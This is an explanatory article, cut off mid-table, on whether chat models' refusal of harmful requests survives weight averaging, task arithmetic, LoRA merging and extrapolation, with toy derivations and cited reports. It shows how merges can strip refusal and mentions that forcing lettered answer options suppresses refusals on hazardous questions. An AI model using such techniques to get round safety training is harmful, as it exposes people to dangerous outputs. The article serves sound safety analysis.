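# Does safe behaviour survive averaging the weights of fine-tuned models?

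## Fine-tuning, weight averaging and refusal

Weight averaging combines several trained neural networks into one. The networks share an architecture, so each parameter, or adjustable number, in one has a counterpart in the others, and the combined network uses a weighted average of each set of counterparts. This is the simplest kind of model merging, which *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) defines as joining the parameters of several networks in a single model with no further training. Chatbot developers use it to combine skills that they trained separately. They have usually trained the original networks to refuse harmful requests as well, but averaging does not guarantee that the combined network will refuse them.

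### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model's weights are the numbers in its calculations that training can change. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes models with between 1 and 27 billion weights. A model's weights, listed in a fixed order, form a vector, θ, so we can picture the model as a point in a space with one dimension per weight.

A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (262,000 entries in Gemma 3). Given the text so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Adding 5 to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

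In pre-training, developers adjust the model's weights until it predicts the next token well across a large body of text, 14 trillion tokens for the largest Gemma 3 model. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or decline them. Fine-tuning adjusts the same weights further, using a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with a completion, and training raises the probability of the completion's tokens. In preference tuning, each example holds a better and a worse reply to the same prompt, and training shifts probability from the worse to the better.

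Models learn to refuse through the same two procedures, supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. Cohere's *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a 111-billion-weight model for businesses, describes training data in which refusal is the preferred reply to prompts that seek, say, hate speech or encouragement of self-harm. A model trained only on such prompts would refuse far too much, so Cohere adds prompts that deserve an answer, including requests for information about sensitive subjects and harmless requests worded and structured like harmful ones. Supervised fine-tuning made the model safer more efficiently, but preference tuning was crucial for limiting needless refusals.

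So the training draws a boundary between prompts that can look very similar, and the logits show how far a given prompt is from it. Suppose a reply to a harmful request could open with "I", as in "I can't help with that", or with "Sure", and that these tokens have logits of 7 and 4. The refusal margin is the logit of the refusing token minus the highest logit of any complying token, which here is 3. While the margin is positive, the refusing token is more likely than any complying token. The margin is a simplification, since a reply can open with a refusal and then comply, but it gives a single number for refusal that can be tracked as the weights change.

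### Averages, extrapolations and task vectors

Take two models with only two weights each, θA = (2, 0) and θB = (4, 6). An affine combination of them is a weighted sum whose coefficients add up to one. Coefficients of 0.75 and 0.25 give

0.75 × (2, 0) + 0.25 × (4, 6) = (2.5, 1.5).

Coefficients of 1 and 1 give (6, 6), which is not an affine combination because they sum to 2. An affine combination is convex if no coefficient is negative. For two models, a convex combination lies on the segment between them, and equal coefficients give the midpoint, (3, 3). If a coefficient is negative, the combination is an extrapolation. For example, coefficients of 1.5 and −0.5 give (1, −3), which is on the same line but outside the segment, on θA's side.

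The condition that the coefficients sum to one matters because affine maps preserve exactly the combinations that satisfy it. Neural networks are not affine in their weights; if they were, this fact would settle most questions about merging.

Most everyday merging recipes are convex. A "uniform soup" of N models gives each a coefficient of 1/N. A "greedy soup" tries the models one at a time and keeps each only if it lowers the loss, the measure of error in training, on held-out data. Task arithmetic looks like something else. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, define a task vector as the weights of a fine-tuned model minus the weights of the model it started from, τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ0. They then edit a model by adding scaled task vectors to it. With several of them the result is

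θ_new = θ0 + Σλᵢτᵢ.

The λᵢ can sum to anything, so this does not look like an average at all. But each τᵢ contains a −θ0, and collecting those terms gives

θ_new = (1 − Σλᵢ)θ0 + Σλᵢθᵢ.

The coefficients now add up to one for any λᵢ, so task arithmetic is always an affine combination of the starting model and the fine-tuned models.

The starting model's coefficient is one minus the sum of the λᵢ. If the λᵢ sum to one, the starting model drops out, leaving an ordinary weighted average of the fine-tuned models. *THaLLE-ThaiLLM* (2026), a report on small language models for Thai and for finance, writes its merge both ways for this reason. If the λᵢ are positive and sum to less than one, the starting model keeps a positive share and the combination is still convex. If they sum to more than one, the starting model's coefficient is negative. With θ0 = (1, 1) and the two toy models above, the task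 vectors are (1, −1) and (3, 5). Adding both at full strength gives (5, 5), which equals θA + θB − θ0 and is therefore an extrapolation, even though both task vectors were added. *ACLArena* (2026), a study of models that acquire skills in successive stages, notes that dropping the sum-to-one constraint lets a developer amplify or weaken individual task vectors. Amplifying them far enough moves the merged model outside the region that the endpoints span.

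Ilharco and colleagues extrapolated deliberately to make a model less toxic. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model, on highly toxic online comments, after which a classifier marked 57% of its output as toxic. They then subtracted a scaled copy of the task vector (the fine-tuned weights minus the original weights) from the original model. This reduced the toxic share from the original's 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on ordinary text (lower means better prediction) rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtracting a random vector of the same size changed neither figure. The experiment measured toxicity rather than refusal, and the model had never been trained to refuse. Still, it is decent evidence that position along a straight line through weight space can correspond to how strongly a model shows a behaviour, even beyond the segment between the original and fine-tuned models.

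Three popular methods fall outside this scheme. *Towards Efficient Reasoning in LLM-Based Recommender Systems via Model Merging* (2026) briefly describes two of them, TIES and DARE. TIES trims the small entries of each task vector and resolves sign conflicts between vectors. DARE drops entries at random and rescales the rest. Both methods give each weight its own coefficients, which depend on the endpoints' values in TIES and on chance in DARE, so no fixed list of coefficients describes the merged model. The third method, SLERP (spherical linear interpolation), interpolates between two models along an arc. Its coefficients depend on the angle between the weight vectors and generally sum to more than one. For vectors at right angles, for example, the halfway point takes about 0.71 of each.

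### Why developers average weights

The main attraction of averaging is that the result takes no more memory or computation to run than a single model. An ensemble, the usual way to pool several models, runs all of them on every prompt and combines their outputs. Averaging also requires no training, only elementwise arithmetic on existing files. The models' weights do need to line up, which in practice means fine-tuning the models from a common start. This tends to keep the loss low on the line between them. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a 35-billion-weight model for office work, describes averaging two parent checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) of the same architecture and lineage. Its merging software first checks that corresponding parts of the two match, and aborts if the match is weak. Afterwards it recomputes samples of the stored average. This catches a corrupted file,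 but a correctly computed average can still behave differently from its parents.

Cohere's use of the method is the most relevant here, because one of the models it averaged was trained for safety. Cohere trained six "experts" from the same instruction-following model, one each for code, safety, mathematics, multilingual use, long documents and retrieval (answering from documents that the model looks up). It averaged them into one model, trained six new experts from that one, and averaged again. Separate teams could work in parallel with their own data and methods, and could shift the balance between skills afterwards without retraining. Staff chose the coefficients by manual search. They also tried SLERP and task vectors and found no significant improvement.

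The coefficients had to sum to one, so increasing the code expert's share reduced some other expert's share, perhaps the safety expert's. Cohere found that raising an expert's share usually improved performance in its own domain, but the accompanying losses in other domains were much less predictable. To limit these losses, Cohere included a little data from other domains in each expert's training.

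Scores fell by 1.8% on average from expert to merged model, with code the least well preserved, and even large changes to the coefficients moved performance in a domain by only 2 to 3%. These results are reassuring about skills in general but much less so about refusal, because an average over many metrics can hide a large loss on a few. The safety of the released Command A does not show how the second merge affected refusal either, because Cohere trained the model further before release. Cohere calls merging "a coarse operation" and credits this later "polishing" phase with the biggest effect on the model's ability to respond safely and helpfully.

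Google DeepMind averages weights at a different point, as part of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates replies and training reinforces those that score well. For Gemma 3, the scores came partly from separate networks called reward models. Google DeepMind used improved versions of two published techniques, WARM and WARP. WARM averages the weights of several reward models, and WARP averages the weights of copies of the chat model itself during training. This stage aimed partly to reduce harmfulness, so averaging was part of how Gemma 3 acquired its safe behaviour. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes Gemma 4's post-training as similar to Gemma 3's.

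Averaging also happens before a model has had any safety training. The base model in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) is a weighted average of the last six pre-training checkpoints, with larger coefficients for the later ones. The average consistently beat each of the checkpoints, which were close together because they were only about 1.6 billion tokens of training apart. This is about the easiest case for averaging, and it is easier than averaging a safety expert and a code expert that different teams trained on different data.

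### How researchers measure refusal

The refusal rate is the share of prompts in a test set that a model declines to answer. A high rate is good on harmful prompts but bad on harmless ones, where it is called the over-refusal rate. Researchers need both measurements, because a model that declined everything would score perfectly on harmful prompts. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully, sometimes after the tester has disguised the request to get past the model's training. The attack success rate and the refusal rate on harmful requests need not add up to 100%, because a model can respond with general advice or gibberish, which is neither a refusal nor harmful.

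All these rates depend heavily on the prompts. Command A over-refused 1.1% of the time on XSTest, a public set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and 7.1% of the time on a set that Cohere built by probing an earlier model for weaknesses. It responded safely to 89.7% of prompts about violence and hate, and to 61.2% of prompts about self-harm.

They also depend on how replies are classified as refusals. A keyword search for stock phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry" takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it misses refusals in unfamiliar words and miscounts replies that apologise and then comply. Cohere trains its models not to apologise when they refuse, so a list built around apologies would undercount their refusals. The alternative is to have another language model read the prompt and classify the reply. Cohere found such judges very accurate at recognising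 refusals but weaker at judging safety itself. When a panel of them had to decide which of two replies was safer, it agreed with human annotators 77.7% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 (kappa discounts agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect).

With these measures, we can ask two precise questions about a pair of models fine-tuned from the same starting model. If both refuse a harmful request, does the model at the midpoint of their weights also refuse it? If only one refuses, as may happen when a developer averages a safety expert with a code expert, how large must the refusing model's coefficient be for the average to refuse?

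## The identity for affine maps and why networks break it

If a network's output were an affine function of its weights, averaging two models' weights would also average their outputs. The function is not affine, because the network's layers multiply weights together.

### The identity and its converse

An affine map has the form T(x) = Mx + b, where M is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. Take points x₁, …, xₙ and coefficients α₁, …, αₙ that sum to one. Then

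T(Σαᵢxᵢ) = ΣαᵢT(xᵢ).

To prove this, work out each side separately. Multiplication by M passes through sums and scalings, so the left side is

T(Σαᵢxᵢ) = ΣαᵢMxᵢ + b.

On the right, every T(xᵢ) brings its own copy of b:

ΣαᵢT(xᵢ) = ΣαᵢMxᵢ + (Σαᵢ)b.

The two sides differ by (1 − Σαᵢ)b, which is zero when the coefficients sum to one. No other step uses that condition. In an example from *Preservation properties* (Baker, 2002), T adds b to its input and the coefficients are ½ and ¼, so the left side contains b but the right side contains only ¾b.

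The proof doesn't need positive coefficients, so the identity also covers extrapolations. For example, T(x) = 3x + 2 sends 1 to 5 and 5 to 17. Combining the inputs 1 and 5 with coefficients 1.5 and −0.5 gives −1, and T(−1) = −1, which equals 1.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 17. Baker's list of combinations includes P − Q + R, which is the form task arithmetic takes with two full-strength task vectors.

Conversely, a map that preserves all affine combinations is affine. Suppose T is such a map, and let L(x) = T(x) − T(0). We can write sx as s·x + (1 − s)·0, which is an affine combination of x and 0. So T(sx) = sT(x) + (1 − s)T(0), and therefore L(sx) = sL(x). Similarly, x + y is an affine combination of x, y and 0 with coefficients 1, 1 and −1. So T(x + y) = T(x) + T(y) − T(0), and therefore L(x + y) = L(x) + L(y). A map with these two properties is linear, so L(x) = Mx for some matrix M. Hence T(x) = Mx +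 T(0), which is affine.

optpku's *Convex Analysis (Rockafellar, 1970)*, a computer-checked version of a standard textbook, proves the converse from combinations of two points alone. Interpolation between pairs is in fact enough. If z lies beyond x on the line from y, then x lies between y and z, and preserving that interpolation forces T(z) to take the value that an affine map would give it. A network whose outputs obeyed the identity on every segment in weight space would therefore obey it for every extrapolation too.

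The converse only guarantees that a non-affine map breaks the identity somewhere. For example, T(x) = x³ is not affine, but it sends −1, 0 and 1 to themselves, so the identity holds at the midpoint of −1 and 1. We therefore can't tell whether a particular merge will go wrong just from knowing that networks aren't affine in their weights.

### Stacked layers multiply weights together

Whether a network is affine depends on whether we vary its input or its weights. A single layer computes Wx + c, where x is its input and W and c hold its weights. The layer is affine in x when the weights are fixed. It is also affine in the weights when x is fixed, because each output is then a sum of weights times fixed numbers. Averaging the weights of two such layers therefore gives exactly the average of their outputs on the same input.

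Between layers, networks apply a non-linear activation function to each number. A common one is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Networks with ReLU are piecewise affine in their input, meaning that the input space divides into regions and the network is affine within each one. This helps little with merging, which changes the weights while the prompt stays the same.

Two stacked layers are not affine in their weights even without an activation function. The smallest example has one weight per layer:

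f = w₂w₁x.

At x = 1, f is just the product of the weights. Let endpoint A have (w₁, w₂) = (2, 0.5) and endpoint B have (0.5, 2). Both output 1. Their midpoint is (1.25, 1.25), which outputs 1.5625. Multiplying out the midpoint shows where the excess comes from:

¼ × (0.5 × 2 + 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 2 × 2) = ¼ × (1 + 1 + 0.25 + 4) = 1.5625.

The first two products are the endpoints' own outputs. The last two are cross terms, which each pair one endpoint's second layer with the other endpoint's first layer. Neither endpoint computes them, so neither was trained to keep them sensible. The number of cross terms grows quickly with depth. The midpoint of two ten-layer networks of this kind has 1,024 terms, and 1,022 of them mix layers from both endpoints.

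The identity still holds exactly if two models differ only in the final matrix, which turns the last layer's output into logits, because the logits are affine in that matrix. It fails if the model also uses the matrix to embed its input tokens. *Model soups* (2022), a study of averaging fine-tuned models, notes that many language models share weights in this way.

### Two refusing models whose average complies

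In the example above, averaging raised the output. It can just as easily lower it. Consider a toy model with two neurons that computes a refusal score,

score = v₁·ReLU(u₁x) + v₂·ReLU(u₂x),

and refuses when the score is at least 0.75. Let x = 1 stand for a harmful prompt.

| Model | u | v | Score | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | refuses |
| B | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | refuses |
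| Midpoint | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | complies |

Endpoints A and B each have one neuron that detects the harmful prompt, but it is the first neuron in A and the second in B. Averaging halves both each detector's output and its weight in the score. Each detector therefore contributes a quarter of what it did before, and together they contribute only half of the original amount.

If B's coefficient is α, the score is (1 − α)² + α². This is below the threshold for any α between about 0.15 and 0.85, which is 70% of the segment. The loss is greater with more models. If N models each keep the detector in a different neuron, their equal average scores 1/N. A larger safety margin would help, since the midpoint of two models would still refuse if both models scored 1.5 or more.

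A and B respond identically to every input, and swapping B's two neurons would turn it into A. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) states the general rule that a network still computes the same function if we reorder the neurons of one layer and reorder the next layer's incoming weights to match. A layer of d neurons has d! orderings (3.6 million for ten neurons), and the number for a whole network is the product over its hidden layers. Two models can therefore compute the same function even when their weights are far apart, and naively averaging those weights then destroys what both models have learned.

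Changes of sign can have an even worse effect. Take

f = v·tanh(ux),

where tanh is a smooth activation function with tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). The weights (u, v) and (−u, −v) give the same function, because the two minus signs cancel. Their midpoint is (0, 0), which outputs zero for every input. If f were a refusal score, the average of two identical refusing models would never refuse anything. *Towards Efficient MCMC Sampling in Bayesian Neural Networks by Exploiting Symmetry* (2023) derives the same cancellation for a tanh neuron inside a deeper network, where the flip must cover the neuron's incoming weights, its bias (the constant it adds) and its outgoing weights.

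*Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (2023) lists permutations, sign flips and rescalings as ways for different weights to give the same function. The two-layer example was a rescaling, since dividing w₁ by 4 and multiplying w₂ by 4 turns (2, 0.5) into (0.5, 2). In all these examples, the endpoints agree on every input, but averaging their weights changes the output. Permutations work with any activation function, while sign flips and rescalings work only with some. Sign flips of this kind need an odd function such as tanh. Most current chat models use activation functions that are not odd, but their layers still contain plain products of weights, such as the value and output matrices in attention, where flipping the signs of both matrices leaves the output unchanged.

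A shared starting model makes the tanh case much less likely. Suppose two developers fine-tune from (u, v) = (1, 1) and reach (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1). At x = 1 the fine-tuned models output 0.720 and 0.788, which average 0.754. The model with averaged weights outputs 0.762, about 1% more. For the outputs to cancel, one fine-tuning run would have had to change the sign of both weights. In larger networks, according to Crisostomi, a common start helps partly because pre-training has already fixed the arrangement of neurons.

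This argument is strongest for behaviour that the starting model already has. If the starting model is a chat model that refuses harmful requests, both fine-tuned models inherit the same refusal neurons. But if it is a pre-trained model that doesn't refuse, and two teams add refusal separately, the two training runs may use different neurons, and something like the ReLU example could still happen.

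### The interpolation gap

We can estimate the size of the discrepancy for any smooth network. Let f(θ) be one output for one fixed prompt, such as a logit, and let δ = θB − θA be the difference between the endpoints. The interpolant is θ_α = (1 − α)θA + αθB. The interpolation gap is its output minus the weighted average of the endpoints' outputs:

gap = f(θ_α) − [(1 − α)f(θA) + αf(θB)].

Let g be the gradient of f at the interpolant, meaning its slope with respect to each weight. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives there, which records how each slope changes as each weight changes. Endpoint A lies at θ_α − αδ and endpoint B at θ_α + (1 − α)δ. Expanding f to second order around the interpolant gives

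f(θA) ≈ f(θ_α) − α gᵀδ + ½α² δᵀHδ,

f(θB) ≈ f(θ_α) + (1 − α) gᵀδ + ½(1 − α)² δᵀHδ.

Multiply the first line by 1 − α and the second by α, and add them. The slope terms are −α(1 − α)gᵀδ and +α(1 − α)gᵀδ, so they cancel. The curvature terms add up to ½α(1 − α)[α + (1 − α)]δᵀHδ, and the bracket equals one. The average of the endpoints' outputs is therefore f(θ_α) + ½α(1 − α)δᵀHδ, and

gap ≈ −½α(1 − α)δᵀHδ.

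The slopes cancel because f is affine to first order, and an affine map takes the average of its inputs to the average of its outputs. The gap comes from the remaining curvature.

For the two-layer example, δ = (−1.5, 1.5). The product w₂w₁ has a second derivative of zero in each weight and a mixed second derivative of 1, so δᵀHδ = 2 × (−1.5) × 1.5 = −4.5. At the midpoint the formula gives −½ × ¼ × (−4.5) = 0.5625, which equals the actual gap, 1.5625 − 1. For the refusal example, δᵀHδ = 4 and the formula gives the actual gap of −0.5. The formula is exact in both cases because f is quadratic along the segment.

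For the tanh example, the formula is only approximate. With endpoints (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and x = 1, it gives a gap of −1, whereas the true gap is −0.76. The approximation gets worse as the endpoints move apart. If we double the weights, the formula gives −4, whereas the true gap is −1.93.

*Model soups* derives an exact version, with the opposite sign because it subtracts the averaged model's output from the average of the outputs. The exact version replaces the curvature at one point with a weighted integral of the curvature along the whole segment. The weight rises linearly from zero at each endpoint to a peak at the interpolant, and integrates to α(1 − α)/2. If the curvature is constant along the segment, this reduces to the formula above. Both versions need f to be smooth. ReLU has a kink where a neuron switches on, so there is a further source of error in ReLU networks when neurons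 switch on or off between the endpoints.

If the curvature stays the same, the gap grows with the square of the distance between the endpoints, so halving δ leaves a quarter of the gap. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) similarly proves that the output of an equal average of any number of models matches the average of their outputs up to an error of order Δ², where Δ is the largest distance from any model to the average. This helps explain why neighbouring pre-training checkpoints, like the six behind A.X K2's base model, are easy to average.

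The effect of distance depends on direction, however, because δᵀHδ measures curvature only along the line between the endpoints. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) compares second-order expansions in the same way and finds that the averaged model and the averaged outputs agree when the weight changes lie in directions of almost no curvature. Endpoints that are far apart in such directions can therefore still average well.

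An experiment in *Watch Where You Linearize* (Hidekel and Raviv, 2026) suggests that fine-tuning does not move the weights in one of these flat directions. Hidekel and Raviv used slopes to predict how a fine-tuned image classifier's outputs would change when they added part of another model's task vector. Slopes measured at the classifier itself gave predictions that had a cosine similarity of 0.949 with the actual changes (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). Slopes measured after a random displacement as long as the classifier's own task vector worked almost as well, at 0.945, but slopes measured at the pre-trained model, which is equally far away, gave only 0.122. So the slopes barely changed in a random direction but changed greatly along the direction of fine-tuning. Strong curvature in a few directions would produce this pattern, though the experiment used an image classifier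 and did not test refusal.

The gap also depends on the coefficient α through the factor α(1 − α), which is zero at the endpoints and largest between them at the midpoint, where it is 0.25. At α = 0.1 it is 0.09, so giving the second model a tenth of the total produces about a third of the midpoint's gap. Beyond the endpoints the factor is negative and its magnitude grows without limit. At α = 1.5 it is −0.75, three times the midpoint's value in magnitude. In the two-layer example, this extrapolation has weights (−0.25, 2.75) and outputs −0.6875, although both endpoints output 1. Extrapolating is therefore riskier than interpolating between the same models.

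H is specific to one output on one prompt, so the gap for the same two models varies from prompt to prompt. It may be negligible on coding questions and large on a harmful request, particularly if curvature is higher in the weights that refusal depends on. If f is the refusal margin, positive curvature along the line makes the interpolant refuse less strongly than the average of its endpoints, and negative curvature makes it refuse more strongly.

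Many analyses of merging apply the same reasoning to the loss instead of the logits. *USA* (2026), a method for training language agents that developers will merge, assumes that each model has reached a minimum of its own loss, where the slope is about zero. Moving that model's weights by a vector d to the merged point then changes its loss by at most about ½λ‖d‖², where λ is the largest curvature, plus a remainder of cubic order. Lowering λ during training therefore lowers this bound on the change from merging. But the loss is an average over many examples, so it could rise only slightly even if the refusal margin fell sharply on a few harmful prompts.

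### Averaging low-rank adapters

Many developers fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains far fewer numbers than ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA freezes a large weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, P and Q, whose product it adds to the frozen one:

W = W₀ + PQ.

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 16, P has 16 columns and Q has 16 rows. Together they contain about 131,000 numbers, against 16.8 million in W₀. The adapter file holds P and Q separately, so it is tempting to merge two adapters by averaging their P matrices and then their Q matrices. This gives

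½(P₁ + P₂) × ½(Q₁ + Q₂) = ¼(P₁Q₁ + P₁Q₂ + P₂Q₁ + P₂Q₂),

whereas the average of the two updates is ½(P₁Q₁ + P₂Q₂). The two-layer example is the smallest case of this, with single numbers in place of matrices. The error is −¼(P₁ − P₂)(Q₁ − Q₂), so it vanishes if the adapters share either factor. A developer could arrange that by freezing Q at a common value and training only P.

Researchers in federated learning, where many clients train on their own data and a server averages the results, have studied this error. *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning* (2024) shows that averaging the factors of m adapters gives m² products, each with a coefficient of 1/m², and only m of them combine factors from the same adapter. With ten adapters, 90 of the 100 products are cross terms, and each adapter's own update has a coefficient of 1/100 instead of 1/10. *Amortizing Federated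 Adaptation* (2026) calls the cross terms "chimeric" because they join factors that different clients trained on different data. According to *CFLoRA* (2026), the error compounds over repeated rounds of averaging and retraining.

Sign flips can also occur here. The adapters (P, Q) and (−P, −Q) make identical changes to the model, but averaging their factors gives zero and erases the update. Sharing a pre-trained model protects against such mismatches less than it does in ordinary fine-tuning, because each adapter's factors are newly initialised, usually with one random and the other zero. If two adapters start from different random factors, they have no shared alignment for training to preserve.

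The remedy is to average the products. However, the average of N updates of rank r can have rank as high as Nr, so it may not fit in an adapter of the original size for further training. *Federated LoRA Adaptation of BiomedCLIP Across Four International Chest X-Ray Cohorts* (2026) approximates the average by keeping only its r largest components. *FedEx-LoRA* (2024) avoids the approximation by keeping the averaged factors as the adapter and adding the difference between the average of the products and the product of the averaged factors to the frozen matrix.

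A developer who only wants a finished model can add each product to W₀ and average the full matrices. The merged weights are then an exact average of the endpoints' weights, but the interpolation gap remains, so the merged model's outputs can still differ from the average of the endpoints' outputs.

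## What would carry over if the logits were exactly affine in the weights

Suppose that on any prompt the averaged model's logits were exactly the weighted average of the endpoints' logits. If the endpoints refused in the same words, every convex combination would refuse too. But refusal could still disappear if the endpoints refused in different words, if the combination were an extrapolation, or if one endpoint complied. The derivations below are original reasoning, not published results, unless credited to a paper.

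Some models do satisfy the assumption. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, build them by replacing a network with its first-order expansion around the starting weights:

f_lin(θ0 + τ) = f(θ0) + τᵀ∇f(θ0).

The slopes ∇f(θ0) stay fixed during fine-tuning, so the logits are affine in the weight change τ, and averaging the weights averages the logits exactly. An ensemble of two ordinary models also averages logits exactly if it combines them before picking each token, as in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024). Such an ensemble shows how exact logit averaging affects refusal.

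### Endpoints that refuse in the same words

Take one harmful prompt and let zᵢ(t) be endpoint i's logit for token t. Suppose every endpoint prefers the same refusing token r, so that zᵢ(r) > zᵢ(t) for every other token t. In a combination with coefficients αᵢ, the lead of r over t is

Σαᵢzᵢ(r) − Σαᵢzᵢ(t) = Σαᵢ[zᵢ(r) − zᵢ(t)].

Every bracket is positive. In a convex combination no coefficient is negative and at least one is positive, so the sum is positive too. The interpolant therefore also gives r a higher logit than any other token.

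The refusal margin is r's lead over the complying token with the highest logit. If logits are affine in the weights, the interpolant's lead over each complying token is the weighted average of the endpoints' leads over that token. Each of those leads is at least that endpoint's margin, so the interpolant's margin is at least the weighted average of the endpoints' margins. The two are equal if the same complying token has the highest logit at both endpoints; otherwise the interpolant's margin can be much larger. For example, if "I" leads "Sure" by 3 and "Here" by 9 at A, and leads them by 7 and 1 at B, the endpoints' margins are 3 and 1, which average 2, but at the midpoint "I" leads both tokens by 5.

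The argument extends to whole replies under greedy decoding, which always picks the token with the highest logit. If both endpoints reply "I can't help with that," then "I" has the highest logit for the first token in both, so the interpolant also starts with "I". All three models then compute the next token from the same text, the prompt followed by "I". The same argument therefore applies to that token and to each one after it, up to and including the token that ends the reply. Every convex combination of the endpoints gives the same refusal, word for word.

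If the endpoints' replies match only for the first few tokens, the guarantee covers only those tokens. After that, the interpolant may be continuing a text that one of the endpoints would not have written, so we can no longer infer that endpoint's preferred next token from its own reply.

The guarantee also applies to each prompt separately, and it preserves shared compliance just as it preserves shared refusal. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) asked two openly available chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The models refused many of the open-ended questions, but when the same questions came with four lettered options, the most likely next token was almost always a letter. If two endpoints pick the same letter, their average will too, even if both firmly refuse the open-ended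 version.

### Endpoints that refuse in different words

Now suppose that A opens its refusals with "I" and B with "Sorry", and that "Sure" is a close second for both.

| Model | "I" | "Sorry" | "Sure" | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 4 | refuses |
| B | 0 | 5 | 4 | refuses |
| Midpoint | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 | complies |

Averaging halves the top logit of each refusing token but leaves "Sure" at 4. If B's coefficient is α, "I" has a logit of 5(1 − α) and "Sorry" has a logit of 5α. Both are below 4 when α is between 0.2 and 0.8, so the interpolant complies on 60% of the segment. The interpolation gap is zero for every logit, so the failure comes from picking the highest one, which is not an affine operation.

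More confident refusals don't necessarily help. Suppose the logits for two refusal openings and "Sure" are (7, −16, 0) at A and (−16, 7, 0) at B. Each endpoint gives "Sure" a probability of only about 0.1%. The midpoint is (−4.5, −4.5, 0), which gives "Sure" about 98%, because each endpoint gives the other's refusal opening a very low logit. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that mixing logits cannot make a response likely if both endpoints find it unlikely. This is not true in general, though it holds in the paper's worked example, where each endpoint gives the same small probability to every response except its most likely one.

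A single model usually opens its refusals in the same few ways. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two older chat models on 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma-7B-1.1-IT opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. *SDialog* (2025), which describes a toolkit for building and analysing dialogue systems, reports that Llama-3 8B gave "I" an average probability of 0.95 as the first token on harmful requests. If a model gives "I" that probability on a prompt, no other token can have more than 0.05, so the margin is at least ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9.

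Across models there is more variety. *Toxicity Detection for Free* (2024) lists "Sorry", "Cannot" and "I" as common openings.

Copies fine-tuned from one chat model will probably open refusals the way it does, so the same-word guarantee plausibly covers their first token. The risk is greater if two teams separately train a pre-trained model to refuse. Cohere's training, for example, discourages apologies, but another team's data might begin every refusal with "Sorry". Even refusals that share a first token can diverge at the second, as "I cannot" and "I apologize" do, and a complying continuation such as "I can" could then score highest, as "Sure" did.

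### Extrapolation and complying endpoints

The same-word proof needed non-negative coefficients. Suppose A is a chat model with a refusal margin of 3 on some prompt, and B is a copy of it that a developer fine-tuned on code, with a margin of 1. Both refuse. If the developer doubles B's task vector to strengthen its coding, the result is

θA + 2(θB − θA) = −θA + 2θB.

If "I" has the same closest rival at both endpoints, its margin in the new model is −1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = −1, so the new model complies. It also complies if the closest rivals differ. "I" leads B's closest rival by 1 at B and by at least 3 at A, so its extrapolated lead over that token is at most 2 × 1 − 3 = −1.

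The same thing can happen without scaling up any task vector. If A has a margin of 3, and B and C are fine-tuned copies of A with margins of 1, adding both task vectors to A at full strength gives θB + θC − θA. With a shared rival, the margin of this model is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1. Each fine-tuning run lowered the margin by 2, so adding both task vectors lowers it by 4, which is more than A's original 3.

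Extrapolating in the opposite direction strengthens refusal, giving 2θA − θB a margin of 5. It may also damage the text. Liu and colleagues mixed the logits of two versions of the chat model Zephyr-7B, with and without preference tuning, and asked the mixture how to make a fake credit card. With coefficients of 10 on the preference-tuned version and −9 on the other, the reply still included a warning against the crime, but its words had begun to run together.

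Merging a refusing model with a complying one can remove refusal even when the coefficients are convex. Let the margins be 3 at the refusing endpoint and −5 at the complying one, with the same refusing token and closest rival. If the complying model has weight w, the interpolant's margin is

3(1 − w) − 5w = 3 − 8w,

which reaches zero at w = 3/8. The refusing model therefore needs more than 5/8 of the total, and an equal average complies. In general, if the refusing model's margin is m and the complying model's is −c, refusal ends at w = m/(m + c). If the closest rivals differ, refusal lasts at least that far, by the same inequality as before.

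If the logits were exactly affine in the weights, the coefficient the refusing model needs would depend on how strongly the other model complies, so no fixed share would always be enough. It would also be hard to rely on one safety expert among many. In an equal average of six models, a safety expert with a margin of 3 would outweigh the other five only if their margins averaged more than −0.6.

### The shape of a refusal curve

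Researchers often plot the refusal rate against the less safe model's weight in the average. This curve can look abrupt even when every logit changes linearly. For example, five prompts might all have a margin of 3 at the refusing endpoint but different margins at the complying one.

| Margin at the complying endpoint | Weight at which refusal ends |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.75 |
| −3 | 0.5 |
| −5 | 0.375 |
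| −9 | 0.25 |
| −27 | 0.1 |

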